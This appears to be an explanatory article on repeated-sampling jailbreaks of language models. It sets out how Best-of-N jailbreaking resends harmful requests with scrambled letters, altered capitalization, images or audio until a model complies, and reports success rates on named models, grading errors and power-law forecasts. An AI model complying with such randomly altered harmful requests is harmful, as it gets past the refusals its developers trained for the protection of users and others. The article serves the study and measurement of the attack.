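# Repeated-sampling jailbreaks and whether training on best-of-n outputs reduces them

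## Random outputs, refusals and the two uses of best-of-n

In a repeated-sampling jailbreak, an attacker repeatedly sends a language model a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse, until it complies. This works because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text partly at random. If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, an attacker can use a short script to send the request a thousand times and expect it to comply about once. Attackers often make small random changes to the wording, which further raise the chance of success.

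Best-of-N jailbreaking, the best-known version of this attack, has almost the same name as best-of-n sampling, a technique developers use to get safer answers. They draw several answers from their own model and keep the one that scores best for safety. They can then train the model to give such answers on the first try. Answering whether that training makes the attack less effective requires both probability theory and measurement.

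### How a model draws a response

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that deployed models generate text this way by default. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers call it a policy when they view it this way.

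Temperature reshapes the probability distribution before the decoder draws a token. The decoder divides every score by the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and scales the numbers so they add to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Suppose the last token would begin a harmful answer and the other three would begin refusals. Halving the temperature cuts the chance of the harmful opening from 2% to less than 0.1%, while doubling it raises the chance to about 8%.

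*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The models complied least often at temperature 1, the highest tested, but this may be because hotter sampling made the text less coherent, not safer. Responses to the same prompt also became less consistent as temperature rose. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) across seeds.

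At temperature 0, the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should get the same answer every time. Larsen still saw 5% to 12% of prompts flip. Some flips came from errors by the model that judged the answers, and some probably came from floating-point arithmetic, which can differ slightly between runs on the same hardware.

Many decoders also discard the least probable tokens before each draw. Rare harmful answers can still get through, because the cutoff applies to single tokens and not to whole responses. A run of ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, passes any ordinary cutoff, yet the run has a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, kept such a cutoff when they asked Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. They did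 not change the wording, and they left the temperature at their software's default of 0.8. An automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, compared with none when the model gave a single answer per request.

### Why safety training leaves a remainder

Much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

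A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt to score the preferred one higher. If a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer to the same request scores −1, the usual formula passes the difference of 3 through a logistic curve and gives about a 95% chance that a human would prefer the refusal. The score only approximates human judgment and can be wrong.

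A policy that maximizes only the score may end up exploiting those errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, which is the model before this training step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the penalty. Developers usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. It is the sum, over all possible responses, of the response's new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

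Suppose the base policy has only two possible responses, a harmful answer with probability *q* = 5% and a refusal with probability 95%. If training lowers the probability of the harmful answer to 0.1%, the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.95), or about 0.046 nats. The divergence would be about 0.051 nats if the trained policy never gave the harmful answer, and zero if training left the policy unchanged.

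The best compromise between reward and penalty comes from multiplying each response's base probability by *e* raised to the power (reward ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this known result. If the refusal has a reward of 1, the harmful answer has a reward of 0, and β is 0.25, the refusal gains a factor of *e*⁴, about 55, and the harmful answer falls from 5% to roughly 0.1%. A larger reward gap or a weaker penalty would lower that probability further, but never to zero, because *e* raised to any finite power is positive.

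In this example, removing the last 0.1% would add only about 0.005 nats, which would increase the penalty by about 0.0012. But the reward would increase by only about 0.001, so the optimum keeps that 0.1%.

Actual training only approximates the ideal solution that formula describes, but measurements are consistent with it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained open-weight models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one greedy answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. For the other 82% of requests, Olmo's chance of a harmful answer may be zero or just too small to show up in 10,000 samples.

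Wolf (2023) had earlier proved, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that within a formal framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Training that weakens a behavior without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Wolf's result concerns longer prompts, whereas repeated sampling doesn't require a better prompt.

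### The arithmetic of repetition

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds against the model under attack. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability, and they found many requests for which it is below 1% but above zero. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

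1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For *p* = 0.001, the formula gives a 0.1% chance of success at *N* = 1, 9.5% at *N* = 100 and 63% at *N* = 1,000. The chance at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, then more slowly because some of the later attempts come in runs that have already succeeded. It reaches 50% after 693 attempts.

When *p* is small and the number of attempts is 1/*p*, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. Similarly, a safety tester who tries a request 1,000 times at *p* = 0.001 has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals.

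The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it does not describe an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the request. If *p* varies between attempts but the attempts remain independent, the product of the separate failure chances replaces (1 − *p*)^*N*. Jones and colleagues use this version to estimate the risk from many different queries, each answered once.

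Researchers usually report results over a whole set of requests. The attack success rate at *N*, written ASR@*N*, is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition formally. Because ASR@*N* is a share of requests rather than responses, a model can have an ASR@1,000 of 63% and still refuse more than 99% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is with a stricter count, which requires every attempt to succeed. This rate falls as *N* grows.

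Because *p* varies between requests, putting the average *p* into the formula does not give the correct ASR@*N*. If one request has *p* = 0.002 and the model never answers another, the average is 0.001, and the formula gives 63% at *N* = 1,000. The true expected figure is 43%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then by the same formula it will flag at least one of 10,000 responses for 63% of requests, even if the model never produces anything harmful. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases reported success on all 50 requests, while the stricter automated judge reported success on half and an informal reading by hand found about 42%. Some of the answers that the phrase search counted as successes were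 incoherent. The 74.0% that Angell and colleagues measured also depends on how often their judge errs.

### Three procedures with one name

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the attacker's use of best-of-n. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an automated attack that randomly alters a request, sends it, grades the answer, and repeats until an answer is harmful or *N* attempts have been made. Each random change, called an augmentation, must leave the request recognizable, as altered capitalization does. Every attempt draws a new augmentation and a new answer, so *p* becomes an average over both, and the formula still holds for a given request.

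In best-of-n selection, the developer's system draws *n* responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) treats this method, also called rejection sampling, as a way to improve a model's answers without retraining the model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that the whole procedure is in effect a policy, since it takes in a prompt and returns a random response. Another policy can therefore be trained to imitate it. Here, capital *N* is always the number of attempts an attacker makes, and small *n* is the number of candidate responses the developer's system draws.

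Balashankar and colleagues use the term worst-of-*N* for the attacker's outcome as the developer sees it, because a defender may assume that the attacker gets the worst of *N* responses. This assumption is slightly pessimistic, since a real attacker stops at the first harmful answer rather than waiting for the most harmful one. The difference does not affect the count of successes if the reward model scores every harmful response below some threshold and every harmless one above it. The lowest of *N* scores then falls below the threshold exactly when at least one attempt has succeeded.

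Suppose a model gives ten responses to a single request, nine refusals and one harmful answer. Best-of-10 selection with an accurate reward model returns a refusal, and would do so even if only one of the ten were a refusal. An attacker who draws the same ten responses gets the harmful answer, because the attack needs only one harmful response to succeed.

### Does repeated sampling still pay?

Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* responses for every one that a user sees. Developers can avoid this extra computation through best-of-*n* distillation, which trains the policy until a single sample has the same distribution as the winner of best-of-*n* selection. An attacker can still sample the trained policy *N* times, so the question is whether repeated sampling remains effective against it.

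The answer depends on what "removing the attacker's advantage" means. It could mean that ASR@*N* falls at a fixed *N*, so that an attacker limited to 1,000 attempts succeeds on fewer requests than before. It could mean that the attacker needs more attempts to reach the same success rate, which matters if attempts cost money or attract notice. Or it could mean that repeating attempts helps less, so that 1,000 attempts do little better than one.

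These readings can conflict. Suppose a defense of any kind lowers *p* on a request from 0.001 to 0.0001. Success within 1,000 attempts drops from 63% to 9.5%, and the attacker needs 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%. With 100,000 attempts, success is practically certain under either value. Whether the defense reduces the gain from repetition depends on how the gain is measured. Going from one attempt to 1,000 adds about 63 percentage points before the defense and fewer than 10 after it. As a multiple of the single-attempt success rate, the gain rises from about 630 to about 950.

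## Repeated attempts with randomly altered prompts

An attacker who keeps sending the same request has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt, which depends on the request's wording. Best-of-N jailbreaking randomly changes the wording before each attempt. Hughes and colleagues found that, on three leading models of 2024, this made the success rate after 500 attempts 3.5 to 22 times as high as with repetition alone.

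### The procedure and the 2024 results

A program randomly alters the request, sends it to the target model, and has a second model grade the answer for harm. It repeats this until an answer is graded harmful or it has made *N* attempts. Each alteration starts from the original request and doesn't depend on earlier results, so the attempts are independent. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights or token probabilities.

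For text, the program scrambles letters within words, changes capitalization and replaces some characters. For images, it displays the request as text in a picture and varies the lettering and the background. For audio, it varies the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken version of the request and adds background sounds.

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio, all at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had flagged. For the Gemini models, they turned off an optional safety filter, since an attacker would do the same.

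They ran the attack once per request and estimated the success rates for smaller *N* by reshuffling the recorded attempts. A request that first succeeded on attempt 1,000, for example, counts as having had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding within 100. For text, the share of requests with at least one success was:

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
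| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each of the 159 requests once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. A test with one attempt per request would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

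On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, and further attempts had diminishing returns. Hughes and colleagues estimated that a 100-attempt run against GPT-4o cost about $9, including grading, while a 10,000-attempt run cost $866 and less than doubled the success rate.

The attack also worked on images and audio. With 7,200 attempts, it succeeded on 56% of requests sent to GPT-4o as images, compared with 87% of those sent as text. Success rates for audio ranged from 59% to 87% across four systems. Hughes and colleagues found that combining the attack with other jailbreaks raised success rates and reduced the number of attempts needed.

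### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the table. There is some evidence on models that reason at length before they answer. In an online discussion of their results, Hughes and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts for o1-mini, an early model of this kind from OpenAI, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini. They thought the extra training had helped "a bit". The version of their article published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds o1 to the systems that the attack gets past.

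*Best-of-N Risk Amplification*, an entry by Promptfoo, which makes testing software for language models, gives a success rate of 92.62% after 1,000 randomly altered attempts on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. That is higher than the 85% for GPT-4o-mini in the table, but differences in requests or grading could explain the gap. Promptfoo also describes a case in which an attack with a trained prompt generator did better than random changes on the first attempt but worse by the fifteenth.

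*Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested mid-sized open-weight models with about 10,000 attempts per request. It left out the most capable commercial models because of limited computing power and because the providers' terms of service forbid such tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, also used only open-weight models, partly because companies often suspended the researchers' accounts for submitting harmful queries. These obstacles help explain why the newer results come mostly from smaller models. A high attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini is weak evidence about a much larger model with different safety training.

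### What the random changes contribute

A high success rate after thousands of attempts could come from repetition alone. To test this, Hughes and colleagues compared 500 unaltered attempts at each request with 500 altered ones, all at temperature 1. With altered text, they succeeded on 24% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their success rates on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 56% and 68%, but the article's text and cost table differ on which model had the higher rate. Dividing these rates by the reported improvements of 3.5 to 22 times suggests that repetition alone succeeded on only about 3% to 19% of requests.

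Repetition alone succeeds more often on some other models. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, drew 1,000 samples per request from Llama 3.1 8B without changing the wording and succeeded on 65% of 100 HarmBench requests. Angell and colleagues reached 74% on the same model with 10,000 samples and a different set of requests. Hughes and colleagues report 94% with 10,000 altered attempts. Random changes can't multiply the success rate when repetition alone already makes it this high, so their benefit looks much smaller on this model than on GPT-4o or Claude.

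Hughes and colleagues suggest that the changes work by adding randomness to the model's input, but randomness alone would not be enough. When an attacker draws a new wording for each attempt, each attempt's chance of success is the average of *p* across the wordings. If the changes raised *p* for some wordings and lowered it equally for others, that average would stay the same and the attacker would gain nothing.

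The average chance of success rises easily when *p* starts near zero, because it has almost no room to fall. Suppose the plain wording succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while one altered version in 200 succeeds 30% of the time and the rest never succeed. The average chance is then 0.3 ÷ 200, or 0.0015, which is 15 times the original. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 5% to about 53%.

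A further experiment suggests that wordings do differ this much. Hughes and colleagues resent each successful text prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages were 25% for images and 15% for audio.

The researchers conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover prompts that work reliably. But 30% is far higher than the success rate of a typical attempt on a difficult request. If every altered version of a request had the same *p* of 0.001, a prompt that had succeeded once would work again only 0.1% of the time. Easy requests, for which many wordings work, account for part of the 30%, but probably not all of it.

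An attacker can save a successful prompt and reuse it. A prompt that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries. A developer who checks a reported jailbreak by sending that prompt once would fail to reproduce it 70% of the time.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Hughes and colleagues sent unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary. The success rate barely rose above that of a single attempt, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

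Randomly altered prompts still worked at temperature 0, where the decoder adds almost no variety. With 10,000 attempts, the success rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, though it was 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The changes to the prompt provide enough variety for the attack to work, so removing randomness from the model's output blocks simple repetition but not this attack.

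When Beyer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at different temperatures without altering the prompts, the jailbreak success rate peaked near temperature 1, then dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent.

### The search for a pattern

If certain changes reliably defeated refusals, a developer could train the model on them or block them. Hughes and colleagues gave the target models lists of successful and unsuccessful altered prompts and asked them to describe each list. The descriptions did not differ noticeably. For audio, the researchers expressed each change as numbers, such as the shift in pitch, and compared these with the content of the requests. They found no significant relationship either.

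Asking a model to compare two lists is a weak test, and a better one might still reveal a pattern. For now, developers have no short list of dangerous changes to train against, so a defense has to lower *p* across a very large number of possible wordings, including many absent from the training data.

### Requests that are hard for every model

The requests showed a clearer pattern, in that the same ones tended to be difficult for different models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one needed, placing those that never succeeded last, and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Separate runs on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models were almost as similar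 as rankings from two runs on the same model. The ranking for a model with a defense called circuit breakers was less similar to the others, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

The actual number of attempts was less consistent, often varying by a factor of ten or more for the same request. Much of this variation is due to chance. With *p* = 0.001, one run in ten succeeds within about 105 attempts, and another needs more than 2,300. A single run therefore gives only a rough estimate of a request's *p*.

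Within each run, the number of attempts each request needed was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, rather than clustering into an easy group and a hard group. About as many requests first succeeded after 10 to 100 attempts as after 100 to 1,000. Because of this spread, the success rate keeps rising as *N* grows, and Hughes and colleagues describe this rise with a power law.

### Grading errors over thousands of attempts

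A grader's false positives add up over repeated attempts, and how often they occur depends on the kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a search for refusal phrases, but on only 2.7% according to a stricter grader. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so the phrase search counted them as successes.

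Random changes to text cause a similar problem. Hughes and colleagues found that their grader sometimes flagged answers that only tried to decode the scrambled message, restated the request, or were too short to be useful. They filtered out many of these automatically and removed others when they read the flagged answers.

Having a person read the flagged answers removes false successes, but it can also understate the attack's success rate. The program stops at the first flagged answer. If a person later judges that answer harmless, the request counts as a failure, even though another attempt might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this is why success rates leveled off at high *N* for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The rates in the table may therefore be slightly too low by the researchers' own standard.

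Studies that rely on an automated grader alone are more likely to overstate an attack's success rate than to understate it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ran several attacks, including best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts, on four open-weight models. People then labeled more than 6,000 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the grader's errors were corrected and the lowest afterward. The researchers also tested other graders on a balanced sample of these answers. Most did little better than chance, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem.

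The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This is crude, because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have produced a harmful one than a request with only one. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If one flag in five is correct, a single flagged answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, while ten have an 89% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The 89% figure assumes that the grader's errors are independent, but a grader may well repeat the same mistake on the same request.

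Grading errors matter most when researchers test a defense, because a safer model produces fewer real successes, so false ones make up a larger share of the total. In the earlier example, a defense cuts the true chance of success within 1,000 attempts from 63% to 9.5%. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured chance falls only from 86% to 67%, and the defense looks much less effective than it is, because most of the remaining flags are false.

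### What counts as a success

An answer can be correctly flagged without giving the attacker everything they asked for. Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. They argue that small pieces of harmful information can still be misused, and describe most of the successful answers as comprehensive. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted partial answers and did not consider whether the instructions would work. Both measures count how often a model stops refusing, which is more often than it gives useful help.

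Beyer and colleagues found that attacks which search for an effective prompt mostly make models refuse less often, and do not make their answers more harmful when they do comply.

A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, although they did not study repeated sampling. Performance on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but by 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. If the same holds for randomly altered prompts, a single success against a stronger model would be more useful to an attacker.

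## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Attack success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more slowly with *N* than it would have if every request had the same *p*. In that case, the failure rate, 1 − ASR@*N*, would be (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially as *N* grows. The model gave a harmful answer to 41% of requests within 100 randomly altered attempts, a failure rate of 59%. With the same *p* for every request, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts would have been 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%, and the success rate 99.5%. The actual success rate was 63% after 1,000 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

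### Easy and hard requests

The measured curve rises slowly because *p* differs between requests. Suppose a test set contains four requests, with *p* equal to 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The chance of at least one success on each is:

| Attempts | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
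| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

For each request, the attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to near certainty when the number of attempts grows a hundredfold. The average success rate across requests rises much more gradually, by 23 to 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. At any *N*, most new successes come from requests whose *p* is close to 1/*N*, because the attacker has already succeeded on the easier ones and still has little chance on the harder ones.

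### A power law fitted to the measurements

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described most of their curves:

−log(ASR@*N*) = *aN*^(−*b*)

The logarithm is natural, *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* sets how fast it falls. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@*N*) is almost the same as the failure rate. For example, at a success rate of 95% it is 0.051, and the failure rate is 0.05. The formula is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and it makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

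For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR@*N*) falls from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.46 at 1,000, a factor of 0.52, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.29. If another tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by 0.52 again, it would be 0.24 at 10,000 attempts. The predicted success rate is therefore 79%, close to the measured 78%.

The researchers made such forecasts systematically by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and extending the line. For text, their forecasts of the success rate at 10,000 attempts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. At 7,200 attempts, the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack reached a high success rate. On some models, including GPT-4o, the data curved slightly below the line, so the attack succeeded more often than a power law predicts.

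Many models had a similar *b*, while *a* varied widely. The lines were steeper for randomly altered prompts than for prompts repeated unchanged, so altering the prompt helps an attacker more as the number of attempts grows.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack might eventually succeed on any request, though they say this needs testing at much larger *N*. The fit can't show whether this is true. For any positive *b*, *N*^(−*b*) shrinks toward zero as *N* grows, so the formula always approaches 100% success, even when the data come from a model that would never answer some of the requests.

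### Where the exponent comes from

Feng and colleagues derived a power law by assuming that each request's *p* is a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. They call their method SABER. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the distribution's shape. The density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1), and the average *p* is α/(α + β).

The failure rate is the average of (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)^*N* only changes the exponent of (1 − *p*) from β − 1 to β + *N* − 1, so the integral has a known solution:

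1 − ASR@*N* = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *N*) / Γ(α + β + *N*)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *N*, the second bracket approaches *N*^(−α), which leaves

1 − ASR@*N* ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

When the success rate is high, this is the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with α in place of *b*.

The exponent depends only on the hardest requests. Most requests that fail on all *N* attempts have a *p* below about 1/*N*. For small *x*, the share of requests with *p* below *x* is proportional to *x*^α, so the share below 1/*N* is proportional to *N*^(−α). The rest of the distribution affects only the constant that multiplies *N*^(−α).

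Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in simulations. With these values, the average *p* is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, so ASR@1 is about 9%. The exact formula gives a success rate of 74% at 100 attempts and 89% at 1,000. If every request had a *p* of 9%, the rate would exceed 99.9% at 100 attempts. The curve flattens because about 12% of requests have a *p* below one in 1,000.

The slowdown also shows up in a single request drawn from this distribution. After *k* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + *k*). It starts at 9% and falls to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The request's difficulty stays fixed, and the chance falls because a long run of failures is evidence that the request was hard from the start.

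With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to about 40% of its previous value, and halving it takes 5.7 times as many attempts. A larger α makes the failure rate fall faster. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one remark, which is inconsistent with their own formula. A defense that divided every *p* by ten would leave α unchanged, and an attacker could offset it by making ten times as many attempts.

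### Forecasts from 100 attempts per request

Feng and colleagues forecast the success rate by estimating α from a small number of attempts and extending the curve from the last measured point. The forecast failure rate at 1,000 attempts is the failure rate measured at 100 attempts, multiplied by (100/1,000)^α.

They tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues used, with all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. One attack made random changes to the text, and the other two used language models trained to write jailbreaks. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of them at random and forecast ASR@1,000 from those alone.

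The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The error is listed as 1.25 in the article's introduction, but 1.66 is the figure in its abstract and the average of the twelve errors in its results table.

The simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true *p* and puts it into the formula for independent attempts. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a *p* of 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. The simpler method will usually forecast too little risk, so it is a weak baseline.

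For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the actual attack success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.62% when scored by one judge, the same figure Promptfoo lists. SABER forecast 89.44% and the simpler method 77.23%. Scoring with the other judge gave an actual rate of 88.59%, a difference of 4.03 points, which is larger than SABER's error of 3.18 points.

The Beta assumption passed a statistical test in nine of the twelve combinations, narrowly missed in one, and failed in two. In those last three, too many requests had a success rate close to 0% or 100%. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which some requests have a *p* of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off below 100%. A hundred ordinary attempts are too few to distinguish a *p* of zero from one in a million. Importance sampling can measure much smaller probabilities by drawing rare outputs more often and correcting for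 doing so.

The exponents also explain why, on GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, an attack with a trained prompt generator, by the fifteenth attempt. In the fitted distributions, ADV-LLM has a higher average *p* than random changes (about 27% compared with 15%) but a lower α (0.16 compared with 0.37). ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and almost never on many others, so repeating it adds little. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of requests, compared with 93% for random changes. The ranking of two defenses could also reverse as attempts increase, so a comparison based on one attempt per request may favor the defense that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

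### Reports of exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a power law does not describe every attack. They sampled models repeatedly on AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, with and without text that an automated search had generated to weaken refusals. As the number of attempts grew, the attack's failure rate fell slowly without this text, roughly as a power law, but much faster with it on several open-weight models.

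They describe both cases with one formula:

1 − ASR@*N* ≈ *C* × *N*^(−ν) × *e*^(−μ*N*)

Here *C* is a constant, and ν plays the same role as α. μ depends on the smallest *p* in the distribution. If some requests have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If no request has a *p* below some minimum, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum of 1%, that factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

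On Llama-3.2-3B, most requests had a per-attempt success probability (*p*) near zero without the added text. With it, even the most resistant requests had a *p* of about 10%. If 10% is the true minimum, the failure rate after 50 attempts is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. On a stronger model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even with the added text. They conclude that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

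They also built a mathematical model based on spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials. The attack corresponds to a magnetic field that pulls the system toward unsafe states. A weak field gives a power law, and a strong one gives exponential growth. In this model, one mechanism can produce both kinds of curve, but each token has only two possible values, so the model is far simpler than a real language model.

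The measurements cover a limited range. The fastest-falling curves flattened at a failure rate of about 0.001, which the researchers attribute to numerical limits in their code. Their results also concern attacks with optimized text, and they agree with Hughes and colleagues that success follows a power law for requests without it.

### A changing exponent and a finite set of requests

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the exponential crossover. He assigns each request a barrier, the negative natural logarithm of its *p*. A request with a *p* of 10% has a barrier of 2.3, and one with a *p* of 0.1% has a barrier of 6.9. An attacker has a good chance of success within *N* attempts only if the request's barrier is no higher than about log *N*.

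If *p* follows a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a barrier above some large value *E* falls as *e*^(−α*E*). This constant rate of decay produces a fixed exponent. Biroli instead found that the barriers roughly followed a normal distribution, whose tail falls ever more steeply, so very hard requests are rarer than the Beta distribution predicts. The exponent should then rise slowly as *N* grows.

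He measured such a rise on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. He calculated the exponent over short stretches of the curve and found 0.33 around 30 attempts, 0.63 around 300 and 0.89 around 3,000. With a stricter automated judge, the values were lower but also rose, from 0.13 to 0.65.

Biroli then fitted his model to data from at most 100 altered prompts per request and forecast the failure rate for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, his forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for forecasts that used the Beta distribution. His model's advantage was smaller in other tests. He also tested 200 HarmBench requests under two stricter grading standards. 86 requests never produced a success in 1,950 attempts under one standard, and 135 never did under the other. Under both standards, every method's forecast came within about 10% of the measured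 failure rate.

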